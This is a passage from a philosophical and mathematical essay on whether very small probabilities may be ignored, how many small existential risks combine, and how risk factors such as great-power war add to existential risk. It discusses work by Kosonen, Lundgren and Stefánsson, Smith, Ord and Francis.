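Condorcet preferred a lower cut-off than Buffon's: 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Bradley Monton, who defends the principle today, ignores anything less likely than about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. Buffon's cut-off is 200 billion times higher than Monton's. Kosonen puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid in the next hundred years at 1 in 15 billion, which is below Buffon's cut-off but above Monton's. Monton thinks each person may choose a cut-off within reason. That may work for private gambles, but Kosonen doubts that it suits ethics, where the question is which outcomes are better, not what one person prefers.

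Lundgren and Stefánsson start from a review by Martin Peterson, who objects that any specific cut-off for ignoring small probabilities is arbitrary. If the cut-off is one in a million, why should someone ignore a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶?

Peterson also considers a rule that avoids numbers by ignoring any risk whose effects nobody could detect afterwards. He rejects it using an example from Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, the first from almost zero, the second from 1%, and the third from 10%. If 1,000 people are exposed to each, each substance kills about five. Doctors could identify the first substance's victims. They could tell that the second had killed about five of the 15 people who died, but not which five. They could not distinguish the third's extra deaths from random variation. It is hard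 to see why those five deaths should not matter just because about 100 other deaths make them undetectable.

The detectability rule works even worse for existential risk, because nobody would be left to confirm that humanity had died out. It would also exclude most indirect effects, because historians can rarely prove that one disaster made a later one more likely.

A third proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no more probable than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radioactive radon gas, are serious, and some man-made risks have no natural equivalent. Peterson himself thinks the cut-off is vague, like the number of hairs a man can have and still be bald. One in a trillion is clearly negligible, but nobody can say whether one in a million is.

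Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that even that depends on how many people are exposed. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death would kill 100 million of them. A defender of the principle therefore has to let the cut-off vary with the context, which leads to Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection.

### A risk spread over many towns

Suppose a rule permits people to ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if it falls on no more than 10,000 people. A new chemical carries that risk and will reach 1,000 towns, each with 10,000 residents. Each town council calculates about a 1% chance that a resident will die, applies the rule, and approves the chemical. Across all the towns, ten million people are exposed and about ten will die. If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

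These figures are invented, but the structure is that of Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma:

1. The rule can apply locally, to one group at a time, or globally, to everyone affected.
2. If it applies locally, each group may ignore its share of a risk that is almost certain to kill someone. The point of the principle was to let people ignore things that will make no difference, and a near-certain death does make a difference.
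3. If it applies globally, the decision-maker has to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, including future people, together with the other chemicals that regulators are likely to approve. Nobody has that knowledge, and gathering even part of it would defeat the aim of saving effort.
4. If the decision-maker may choose between the two, the rule both permits and forbids ignoring the same risk.

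Expected-value reasoning works better in the local case because expected losses can be added together. Each of the thousand councils would record an expected loss of 0.01 lives, for a total of ten, without needing to know what the others were deciding. Under the cut-off, each council would record zero, so the total would also be zero.

The global half of the dilemma is less damaging in practice than in theory. A national regulator often knows roughly how many people a chemical will reach, and could apply the cut-off to them as a group. This would not cover future chemicals or future people, but it would take the ten deaths into account.

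### Two paints for a playground

Another of Lundgren and Stefánsson's arguments applies only to versions of the principle that ignore small risks completely. In their example, an analyst has to rank two paints for a playground by health risk alone. One paint is harmless. The other contains a chemical that causes cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the probability that such a child will use the playground is below the cut-off. These versions of the principle imply that the two paints are equally good.

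But the harmless paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if a child with the condition turns up. Decision theorists say it statewise dominates the other paint, and most of them think a rational person never treats a dominated option as equally good. The principle also implies that there is no reason to take even a free precaution against a negligible risk.

Terje Aven and Azadeh Seif replied that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". A rejoinder, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), clarified the dilemma. Stefánsson and Lundgren's original article had already considered tying the cut-off to how well someone knows the probability, so that only well-understood risks could count as negligible. They argued that the same problems arise at every level of confidence that has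 a cut-off.

The playground example is compatible with a modest practical use of the principle. An analyst with one afternoon to compare fifty paints may reasonably leave the rarest risks until last. But this only affects the order in which the analyst investigates risks, and gives no reason to ignore the cancer risk after discovering it.

### Abnormal events

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, keeps the cut-off but applies it to how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable. An event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A particular ticket winning the lottery is far less probable than a late bus, but it needs no special explanation because some ticket had to win. Smith calls this the "normic" view of risk.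 He allows people either to leave sufficiently abnormal possibilities out of their expected utility calculations or to count everything.

One advantage of ignoring risks based on abnormality rather than probability is consistency. Suppose the probability cut-off is 1 in 15,000, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a house contains asbestos, which could be either of two equally likely types. Each type then has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the owner may ignore the risk if she lists the types separately but not if she lists them together. Abnormality avoids this problem because finding asbestos of either type is exactly as abnormal as finding whichever type is less abnormal, so dividing the risk cannot make all of it negligible.

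Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, raise three objections to the normic rule. First, the playground argument works just as well if the child's condition is abnormal instead of rare. Second, some abnormal conditions, such as Addison's disease, can kill but are cheap to treat, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Third, the worst version of a danger may be the most abnormal, so the rule might exclude the cases that matter most. For example, a high level of radon is both more abnormal and more dangerous than a low one.

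Smith offers two answers to the playground argument. One is to accept that the paints are equivalent for someone who is entitled to ignore the risk. The other is to use ordinary expected utility to break ties, which would select the harmless paint. The tie-breaker prevents violations of dominance, but it works only when everything else is equal. If the committee also cared about price and the harmless paint cost a penny more, the rule would allow it to choose the paint that might cause cancer.

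His answer to the medical and radon cases is that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but perhaps not after finding a bite. If a builder knows only that radon levels are usually low, a high level would need no special explanation, so the builder may not ignore that possibility. If the materials had passed thorough tests for radioactivity, a high level would need a special explanation, and the builder could ignore it. This is a good reply to the examples, but it makes the rule depend on judgements about what needs a special explanation, and people may disagree about those.

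Smith accepts that his theory sometimes permits people to ignore extreme outcomes, and considers this an advantage. In one example, a shopper is choosing between two shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car. The collision would keep the envoy from urgent negotiations and lead to a global nuclear war. In an expected utility calculation, this possibility could outweigh distance and prices. Smith thinks the shopper is permitted to ignore the possibility.

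Smith is probably right about the shopper, but many indirect pathways are less strange. If a nuclear-armed state were losing a conventional war, its use of a nuclear weapon would need no elaborate explanation. By Smith's own test, a government would then have to consider that possibility before starting the war.

### What to discount

Someone who keeps a probability cut-off has to decide what it applies to. Kosonen examines several answers.

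Naive discounting removes every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. The probability that an asteroid causes extinction this century might be above the cut-off, while the probability that one does so in any particular hour is far below it. The same problem arises in the coin game, where each possible length above 13 flips has a probability below Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, but the probability that the game lasts longer than 13 flips is 1 in 8,192.

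A natural way to avoid arbitrary divisions is to treat two outcomes as different only if one is better than the other, but this would still split extinction into many improbable outcomes, because extinction on one day is slightly better or worse than extinction on the next. Ignoring very small probabilities would then mean ignoring extinction, however high its total probability, which Kosonen calls absurd.

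Tail discounting avoids the problem by ordering all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small slice of probability at each end. Dividing an outcome more finely does not change its place in the order, so the slices stay the same size. Kosonen considers this version more plausible, and it can respect dominance if expected utility breaks ties. However, people who follow it can be led through a series of individually attractive trades that leaves them certain to lose.

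State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. One version compares each action with doing nothing and, if the states in which the action would make a difference are improbable enough, ignores them. Kosonen shows that this too can violate dominance. Suppose humanity will survive for a billion years without a space programme, and the cut-off is just above 2%. Programme 1 offers a 3% chance of surviving for two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. Programme 2 offers a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. Suppose also that Programme 1 does at least as well as Programme 2 in every state, and better in some. The rule still recommends Programme 2, because it ignores the chance of five billion years in both cases, which leaves Programme 1 with an expected 1.03 billion years and Programme 2 with 1.04 billion.

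### Whether discounting removes the case for reducing extinction risk

If small probabilities can be ignored, the case for working on extinction risk could fail because the risk itself is too small, because the huge future that makes it important is too improbable, or because each person's effect on the risk is too slight. Kosonen argues that the case fails for none of these reasons.

She cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which is above any reasonable cut-off. Tail discounting could keep extinction in the calculation even if it were very improbable. There is a fair chance of a future worse than extinction, such as one with more suffering than happiness, and a fair chance of a better one, so extinction lies towards the middle of the range of outcomes. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks nothing could be worse than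 extinction, since extinction would then be at the very end of the range.

Kosonen compares several uses of $10,000. Malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives. On assumptions she describes as very conservative, spending the money on AI safety would reduce the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction by 1 in 10 billion. That saves more lives in expectation than the nets if over 25 billion people are still to come. The threshold is 125 trillion people for pandemic prevention and 83,000 trillion for asteroid detection. If humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts another 87,000 years with a population of 11 billion, about 12 trillion more people will live. That is far above the threshold for AI safety, but below the thresholds for pandemic prevention and asteroid detection.

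So discounting can change which work is worth funding even if it does not refute the general case. The conclusion about AI safety also relies on an assumed benefit per dollar that nobody has measured. If only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, as in the fertility projection that Thorstad cites, AI safety would do roughly as much good as malaria nets.

The hardest argument to answer is about individual influence. A donor who reduces the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion will almost certainly make no difference, because the catastrophe would either happen anyway or never have happened. Under state discounting, the donor should ignore the tiny chance that the donation prevents the catastrophe and buy malaria nets instead.

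Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone deflects it. Suppose many countries have defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, but if enough of them try, one will probably succeed. Trying requires a small sacrifice. If each country ignores its own tiny chance, none of them tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits. To avoid this, people who discount small probabilities must consider what they and others could achieve together. But people working on extinction risk also have a much larger chance of making a difference together than any of them alone. Kosonen concludes that discounting fails to undermine the case for reducing extinction risk either way. If people should consider their joint chance, they have reason to reduce the risk. If they should not, discounting is implausible because it leads to disaster in the asteroid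 example.

The argument is strong, but the joint chance still has to exceed the cut-off. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's cut-off but below Buffon's, so someone using Buffon's would have to count more money, or more people, as part of the same effort. She leaves open exactly how to do this.

Joint reasoning does not give people a reason to pay the stranger in the pub. Kosonen considers a vast number of people who all receive the same implausible promise from someone who claims to have magical powers. Even if everyone pays, the chance that anyone benefits remains tiny, because every payment depends on whether he has those powers. In the asteroid case, by contrast, each attempt adds to the chance of success.

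### A thousand improbable pathways

A lesser disaster might lead to an existential catastrophe in many ways. A pandemic could weaken a government that was guarding dangerous pathogens, start a war over vaccines, or bring to power a regime that later makes a fatal mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 such pathways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and at most one of them can happen. An analyst using Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would ignore every pathway, even though their combined probability is 1%, a hundred times the cut-off.

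The different rules treat this case as follows.

| Rule | What happens to the 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Naive discounting, each pathway separate | It disappears |
| Naive discounting, all pathways grouped | All of it remains |
| Tail discounting, if these are the worst outcomes | About 0.99% remains |
| State discounting, applied to a measure that blocks one pathway | The measure counts for nothing, except to break a tie |
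| Smith's normic rule, if every pathway is sufficiently abnormal | It may disappear |

Grouping the pathways before discounting solves this example, and it seems reasonable because they all end in the same kind of catastrophe. But the same reasoning applies to pathways from different risks. If 200 lesser risks each had a separate 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to existential catastrophe, an analyst who grouped pathways only within each risk would still ignore all 200, though together they would come to about 1%. The reasoning also applies over time, since a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year is below the cut-off but amounts to about 0.5% over a century. Avoiding these problems requires grouping every contribution to existential risk over the whole period that matters, and Lundgren and Stefánsson say nobody can apply the rule at that global level.

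An analyst also cannot group pathways that nobody has thought of. Someone who had identified only five of the 1,000 would estimate their combined probability at 1 in 20,000 and ignore it. Grouping therefore works better when the analyst estimates the total without listing every pathway, for example by judging how much a major war would raise existential risk overall.

Even then, a government might have to choose its precautions one at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 measures would block one pathway. Under state discounting, the government would reject every measure because each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference, leaving the full 1% risk in place. It could avoid this by judging the measures as a single programme, which applies Kosonen's point about joint action to one decision-maker.

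Smith's rule is consistent about how to divide the risk and avoids the asbestos problem, but it has a serious drawback. A group of pathways is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member, so adding more pathways of the same kind never makes the group harder to ignore. If each of the 1,000 pathways would need a sufficiently special explanation, his theory permits someone to ignore a 1% chance of existential catastrophe.

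Once all the pathways are grouped, the cut-off has little effect. A pathway with a probability of 1 in 100,000 counts as a thousandth of the total, and whether it is worth blocking may depend on the cost. Grouping does not make every imaginable chain of events a serious concern. A thousand pathways add little if they all rely on the same improbable assumption, because their total probability cannot be higher than that of the assumption.

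### When the analysis may be wrong

All these rules take the probability as given, but someone has to estimate it, and the estimate may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

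P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A risk that seemed a thousand times too small to consider would then slightly exceed a cut-off of one in a million.

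The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Even though lives depend on it, hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations in the studies Ord and colleagues review.

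An argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a mistake. For example, an astronomer predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs an adequate theory of gravity, a model that includes the right bodies with the right positions and speeds, and correct arithmetic. If each has a 99% chance of being good enough, the chance that all three are is only about 97%.

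If the argument behind a risk estimate might be flawed, the true probability of catastrophe could be lower or higher than reported. When the reported probability is close to zero, the true one can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Correcting for this uncertainty hardly matters for larger risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

For indirect pathways the correction could be large, because an argument about what happens after a war depends on politics and economics as well as physics. Suppose a study concludes that a limited nuclear war would have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction. If there is a 10% chance that the study is badly flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction after such a war if it is, the overall chance is about 0.1%, a thousand times the study's figure. Both percentages are invented, and the second is especially hard to estimate, because a flaw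 in an argument for safety is not itself evidence of danger. If a second, independent argument for the study's conclusion also had a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1%, and the risk from possible errors would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is Buffon's cut-off.

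## The arithmetic of combining many small risks

A risk that looks negligible by itself can still matter as part of a total, so anyone who sets small risks aside needs to know what they come to together. The calculation is short if the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe makes no difference to the chance of another. Humanity has to survive every risk, so its chance of surviving them all is the product of its chances of surviving each. With n existential risks of probability p₁ to pₙ, the total risk is

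1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) applies this standard formula from probability theory to extinction. Each p is the chance that a catastrophe would happen if nothing else had ended humanity first.

For ten independent risks of 1%, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%, about the same as a single risk of 10%. Adding the ten gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which two of the catastrophes would have happened. Someone who worked only on a 10% risk, because it was ten times as large as any of the others, would neglect almost as much risk from the ten smaller ones combined.

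The conclusion is different if the small risks are smaller. Adding ten risks of 0.1% to one of 10% raises the total only to 10.9%, so ignoring all ten makes little difference. Adding a hundred would raise it to 18.6%. The number of small risks therefore matters, and a list of the ones people have thought of may be far too short.

A large total matters most when a single measure affects many of the small risks. It does not by itself make any one of them worth working on. With ten 1% risks, a measure that cut every risk by a tenth would lower the total by 0.9 percentage points, while a measure that halved only one would lower it by less than 0.5.

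Adding up probabilities also assumes that the outcomes are about equally bad. The online encyclopedia entry *total existential risk* defends this assumption by arguing that extinction and permanent collapse are both incalculably worse than a future in which humanity achieves its full potential. It makes exceptions for futures full of suffering, which could be much worse than extinction, and for risks from technologies, such as AI, that could also help humanity reach its potential.

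### Dependence and common causes

Real risks are rarely independent. However they are related, the chance that at least one disaster happens cannot be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. For ten disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening, that chance is between 1% and 10%.

| How the disasters are related | At least one happens | Two or more happen | All ten happen |
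|---|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| They are independent | 9.6% | 0.4% | Practically never |
| They exclude one another | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If any one of the disasters would end humanity, only the chance that at least one happens matters. For fixed individual probabilities, that chance is lowest when the disasters overlap as much as possible. With one 10% risk and ten 0.1% risks, it must be between 10% and 11%, so dependence between the risks makes almost no difference.

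The effect reverses for disasters that humanity could survive separately but not together. Suppose two such disasters each have a 10% chance of happening. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent, 10% if they always coincide, and zero if they never do. An encyclopedia entry uses the term *compound existential risk* for events that threaten humanity in combination, whether or not any of them would do so alone. Its example is climate change, which may be a small existential risk in itself but could also set off a race to build AI by increasing international tensions.

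Economists have studied a similar problem with individual deaths. In 1980 Ralph Keeney proved that avoiding catastrophes, in which many people die at once, always conflicts with sharing risk equally. He assumed that each person's risk was independent of everyone else's. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended his proof to related risks and derived the conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic.

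Risks are often correlated because they share a cause. Suppose a war between great powers has a 10% chance of happening, and there are ten existential risks, each with a probability of 9.1% if the war happens and 0.1% if it does not. Each risk still has an overall probability of 1%, as before. If the risks are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 61% with the war and 1% without it, or 7% overall. Treating the ten risks as fully independent would give 9.6%, which is a tolerable error in an estimate this rough.

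A list of the ten existential risks would be a poor guide to what to work on, because it would omit the war, a lesser risk that does its damage by making them more likely. Preventing the war would lower the total risk by 6 percentage points, assuming that the war causes the increase, while eliminating any one of the ten would lower it by about half a point. These probabilities are invented, but the same thing happens whenever one event makes many catastrophes more likely.

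*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on risk in an interconnected world, criticises researchers for treating existential risks as nearly independent. That assumption makes it reasonable to ask which risk is biggest and to divide the work into areas such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The example of the war supports this criticism, but mainly as an objection to how people choose what to work on, because an estimate of total risk that assumes independence may be roughly right even when the priorities drawn from it are badly wrong.

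### Exposure over decades and centuries

The same formula covers one risk that people face repeatedly. If the probability is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An annual risk of 0.1% becomes 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

Years are not independent if nobody knows the annual risk. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. The average is still 0.1%, and the risk over a century is 9.1%, close to the 9.5% that a known annual risk of 0.1% would give. Over a thousand years, it is 43% instead of 63%. Each year that humanity survives is some evidence that the annual risk is zero, so a calculation that uses the average every year overstates the long-run risk.

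A small annual risk can be well worth reducing if the reduction lasts. Under a constant annual risk p, humanity can expect to survive for 1/p years. Howes points out that permanently halving the risk doubles this, adding another 1/p years. Halving an annual risk of 50% therefore adds only two years, while halving one of 1% adds a hundred. In Thorstad's simplest model, by contrast, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is, because the cut lasts only one century.

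Lesser disasters also recur. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each one adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, pandemics add about 0.1 percentage points over a century and 1 percentage point over a thousand years. But the thousand-year figure assumes that the world will stay as vulnerable as it is now.

### Equal cuts to unequal risks

In Appendix D of *The Precipice*, Ord explains that because survival chances multiply, taking a given number of percentage points off a larger risk does more good than taking the same number off a smaller one. Suppose humanity faces independent risks of 50% and 10%. Its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Taking one percentage point off the larger risk raises that chance to 0.51 × 0.9, or 45.9%, a gain of 0.9 points. Taking one point off the smaller risk instead raises it to 0.5 × 0.91, or 45.5%, a gain of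 0.5 points.

Avoiding one catastrophe is useful only if humanity also avoids the other. Half the benefit of reducing the 10% risk is lost because the 50% risk destroys humanity anyway, whereas only a tenth of the benefit of reducing the 50% risk is lost to the smaller one. Eliminating the larger risk would raise the chance of survival by 45 percentage points and eliminating the smaller would raise it by 5, so the larger is nine times as valuable to eliminate although it is only five times as large.

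*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a more extreme case. Humanity faces two catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%). The first change looks smaller, but it is the larger proportional improvement, multiplying the overall chance by 2.25 rather than 2.

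They also work out how to divide a budget among independent risks. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk and a the amount by which each extra dollar raises that chance. An extra dollar multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + a/s, so it should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. As spending raises s for that risk, its ratio climbs until it matches the next lowest, and from then on spending should be split between the two. They assume that the thousandth dollar spent on a risk raises s by as much as the first.

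When all the risks are small, these differences nearly vanish, because every s is close to 1. If the risks are 1% and 0.1%, cutting the larger by 0.05 percentage points is worth less than 1% more than cutting the smaller by the same amount. A measure against the smaller risk would be better if it removed just 1% more risk per dollar. Nobody knows the cost of reducing existential risk nearly that accurately, so Ord's result gives no practical reason to neglect small risks when all of them are small. It gives a stronger reason when another risk is very large, because that risk lowers the value of reducing the others.

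Ord also proposes that when a set of risks is equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to each one's contribution to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* praises his mathematics of combined risk but objects that he does not justify this rule, which it traces to a conjecture by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk. It adds that the risks may differ greatly in tractability, since many of the remaining problems in biosecurity are matters of engineering and regulation, while the danger from AI is poorly understood.

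The rule of spending in proportion to risk follows if we make the plausible assumption that doubling the money spent on any risk always removes the same fraction of it. The benefit of the last dollar is then proportional to the remaining risk divided by the money already spent, so it is equal across risks when spending is proportional to the remaining risk. If one risk of 10% and ten of 0.1% remain, each small risk should get a hundredth as much as the large one, and the ten together should get a tenth as much.

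### Adding probabilities and adding harms

Ten existential risks of 1% each add up to a substantial chance of existential catastrophe, but ten disasters that each kill 10% of humanity do not add up to extinction. If each disaster kills a tenth of the people then alive and nobody is born in between, 35% of the population survives, which is 2.8 billion of today's 8 billion. It would take 130 such disasters in a row to leave fewer than 10,000 people.

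For ten disasters to kill all 8 billion people at 800 million each, the share of the remaining population killed would have to rise from 10% in the first disaster to 100% in the tenth. If the population recovers between disasters, even a very long series might never bring humanity close to extinction.

The total risk combines each disaster's chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Suppose each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of leaving humanity unable to recover. If society fully recovers after each one, the total is 1%. If the damage accumulates so that each disaster is twice as likely as the last to be unrecoverable, the chance rises from 0.1% for the first to 51% for the tenth, and the total is 72%. The doubling is an invented figure, and a real one has to come from evidence about how disruptions worsen one another. But the total depends far more on this figure than on the death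 toll of any single disaster.

Expected deaths are easier to combine because they can be added whether or not the disasters are related, as long as no one's death is counted twice. A thousand local accidents that each kill a thousand people cause as many deaths as one disaster that kills a million, but they may add nothing to existential risk. Many small harms can therefore equal a catastrophe in the suffering they cause without posing the same threat to humanity's survival.

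### Whether small risks to many people add up morally

Some philosophers deny that harms to different people can always be added together. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a case in which there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed, while a hundred Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either remove the danger to New York or save the Texans. Protecting the New Yorkers prevents 800 deaths in expectation, so anyone who adds up expected harms will choose to protect them.

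Many people are reluctant to add up harms without limit, because enough headaches would then outweigh a death. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in which each person has a claim against being harmed, and we add up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest individual claim on the other side. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* explains this test through people's duties to one another. Someone would have to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But nobody has to give up both legs to save a stranger, so enough people losing both legs could outweigh a death.

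Voorhoeve's rule needs to be extended to cover risk. On the "ex ante" view, a person's claim weakens as their probability of harm falls. A New Yorker's claim is then equivalent to a ten-thousandth of a death, which is too weak to count against a Texan's. On the main alternative, the "ex post" view, what matters is whether somebody will be seriously harmed, even if nobody knows who. The most common versions of this view also favour the Texans, because probably no New Yorker will die.

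Francis rejects both views. The ex ante view seems clearly wrong about a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk would be only one in ten thousand, so the view would still give priority to saving one identified Californian.

The objection to the ex post view concerns a lottery with 100 million tickets, one of which is fatal. If 99 million people hold a ticket, someone will almost certainly die, and the ex post view forbids letting the lottery go ahead, even to prevent 99 million broken fingers. If only Bill holds a ticket, his risk is one in 100 million, and letting the lottery go ahead to prevent the broken fingers is obviously permissible. Bill's own risk is the same in both cases, so whether a broken finger counts would depend on how many other people share his risk. But Francis thinks the claims of separate people should be compared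 one at a time.

Under this principle, if the New Yorkers' claims count in the lottery that is certain to kill 800 of them, each person's claim would still count if that person were the only one at risk. The claims must also count if a single event would kill either everyone or nobody. Francis concludes that a small risk of a harm always counts against the certainty of the same harm, so the claims of enough New Yorkers can outweigh those of the Texans.

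Francis separates whether a claim counts from how much it weighs. A claim against a small risk of death counts because death is so serious, but its weight and its power to exclude lesser claims are proportional to the probability of death. This has an awkward implication when one random Californian will be killed unless everyone in Texas gets a migraine. Each Californian's claim is too weak to exclude the migraines, and enough migraines would outweigh the death. Joe Horton considers any theory with this implication inadequate.

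Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment. On a rough estimate, air pollution from making the equipment could kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should stop offering in-flight entertainment. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if production were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. The example shows that people react differently to identified and unidentified victims, but not that they are right to do so.

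Lazar wants to accept three judgements: that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches, that preventing enough headaches can matter more than removing a tiny risk of death, and that people may keep choosing to prevent the headaches even though someone will eventually die. Driving is an everyday example of a repeated small risk. Francis cites about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. At that rate, ten million independent trips have a 63% chance of causing at least one fatal injury, and most of the trips may be for something trivial. Lazar argues that the three judgements are compatible if a theory includes both the ex ante and ex post perspectives.

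Lazar thinks the number of people affected can sometimes change who has a claim in the first place, and Francis disagrees. On Lazar's view, for example, someone might have to give up the chance to save both their own legs if this would spare enough other people from losing one leg each. If Lazar is right, the argument from Bill's lottery ticket is much weaker. Francis warns that anyone who abandons one-at-a-time comparison needs another explanation of why no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but Lazar tries to provide one in his account of duties of rescue.

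The dispute affects budgets, since a government may have to choose between treating people who are already ill and preparing for an unlikely pandemic. On the ex ante view, treatment would take priority no matter how many people the pandemic threatened, as long as each person's risk was small enough. Emma Curran has raised the same problem for small chances of benefiting future generations. On Francis's view, a 0.1% risk of death for each of 8 billion people would count in full, as 8 million expected deaths.

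## Models of indirect pathways to existential catastrophe

The idea of a risk factor, which Ord applies to climate change, can be used to measure how much a war or a failing government adds to existential risk. He calls the opposite, anything that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe, a security factor. He took the approach from global health research. Statisticians can sort deaths by immediate cause, such as lung cancer or heart disease, but they can also estimate how many fewer people would die if nobody smoked. Smoking is missing from a list of immediate causes because the deaths it leads to are counted under those diseases.

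People who work on existential risk mostly use lists of immediate causes. In *#72*, a podcast interview about his book (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says they tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to ease tensions between China and America. Yet he puts the risk from asteroids far below 1% per century and thinks that making war between great powers impossible would remove about a tenth of all existential risk.

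### Measuring a risk factor

Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the present world with one in which the factor is as low as people could get it. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, the contribution of F is

P(X given F at its present level) − P(X given F at its lowest achievable level).

For a security factor, the comparison is with the highest achievable level. Ord suggests that better education might be one.

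Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and the probability of existential catastrophe is 12% if the war happens and 7% if it does not. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 7% = 8%, one percentage point higher than if there were no chance of war. Even if the war itself would leave most of humanity alive, halving the chance of war would lower the total to 7.5%, a reduction five times as large as that from eliminating a direct risk of 0.1%.

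War's contribution to existential risk depends on the lowest achievable chance of war, because nobody can make war impossible. If diplomacy could lower that chance to 5% at best, the contribution would be 0.75 percentage points. In this example, each percentage point off the chance of war lowers existential risk by the same 0.05 points. The effect of other factors may be less even. Half a degree of warming might matter little at first and a great deal later, so warming's total contribution would be a poor guide to the value of preventing the next half degree.

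### Causation and correlation

The calculation works only if war itself causes the extra risk. A hostile rivalry that makes both war and existential catastrophe more likely could produce the same figures. Suppose there is a 60% chance of such a rivalry, it leads to war a third of the time, and war never happens without it. Existential risk is 12% with the rivalry and 2% without it, whether or not there is a war. If there is no war, the chance of a rivalry is 50%, so the average risk is 7%, compared with 12% if there is a war.

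| | War causes the extra risk | Rivalry causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 20% | 20% |
| Existential risk if there is a war | 12% | 12% |
| Existential risk if there is no war | 7% | 7% |
| Total existential risk | 8% | 8% |
| Total if diplomats prevent the war but the rivalry continues | 7% | 8% |

If the rivalry is the cause, keeping the peace would save many lives but would not lower existential risk. Ending the rivalry would lower it from 8% to 2%.

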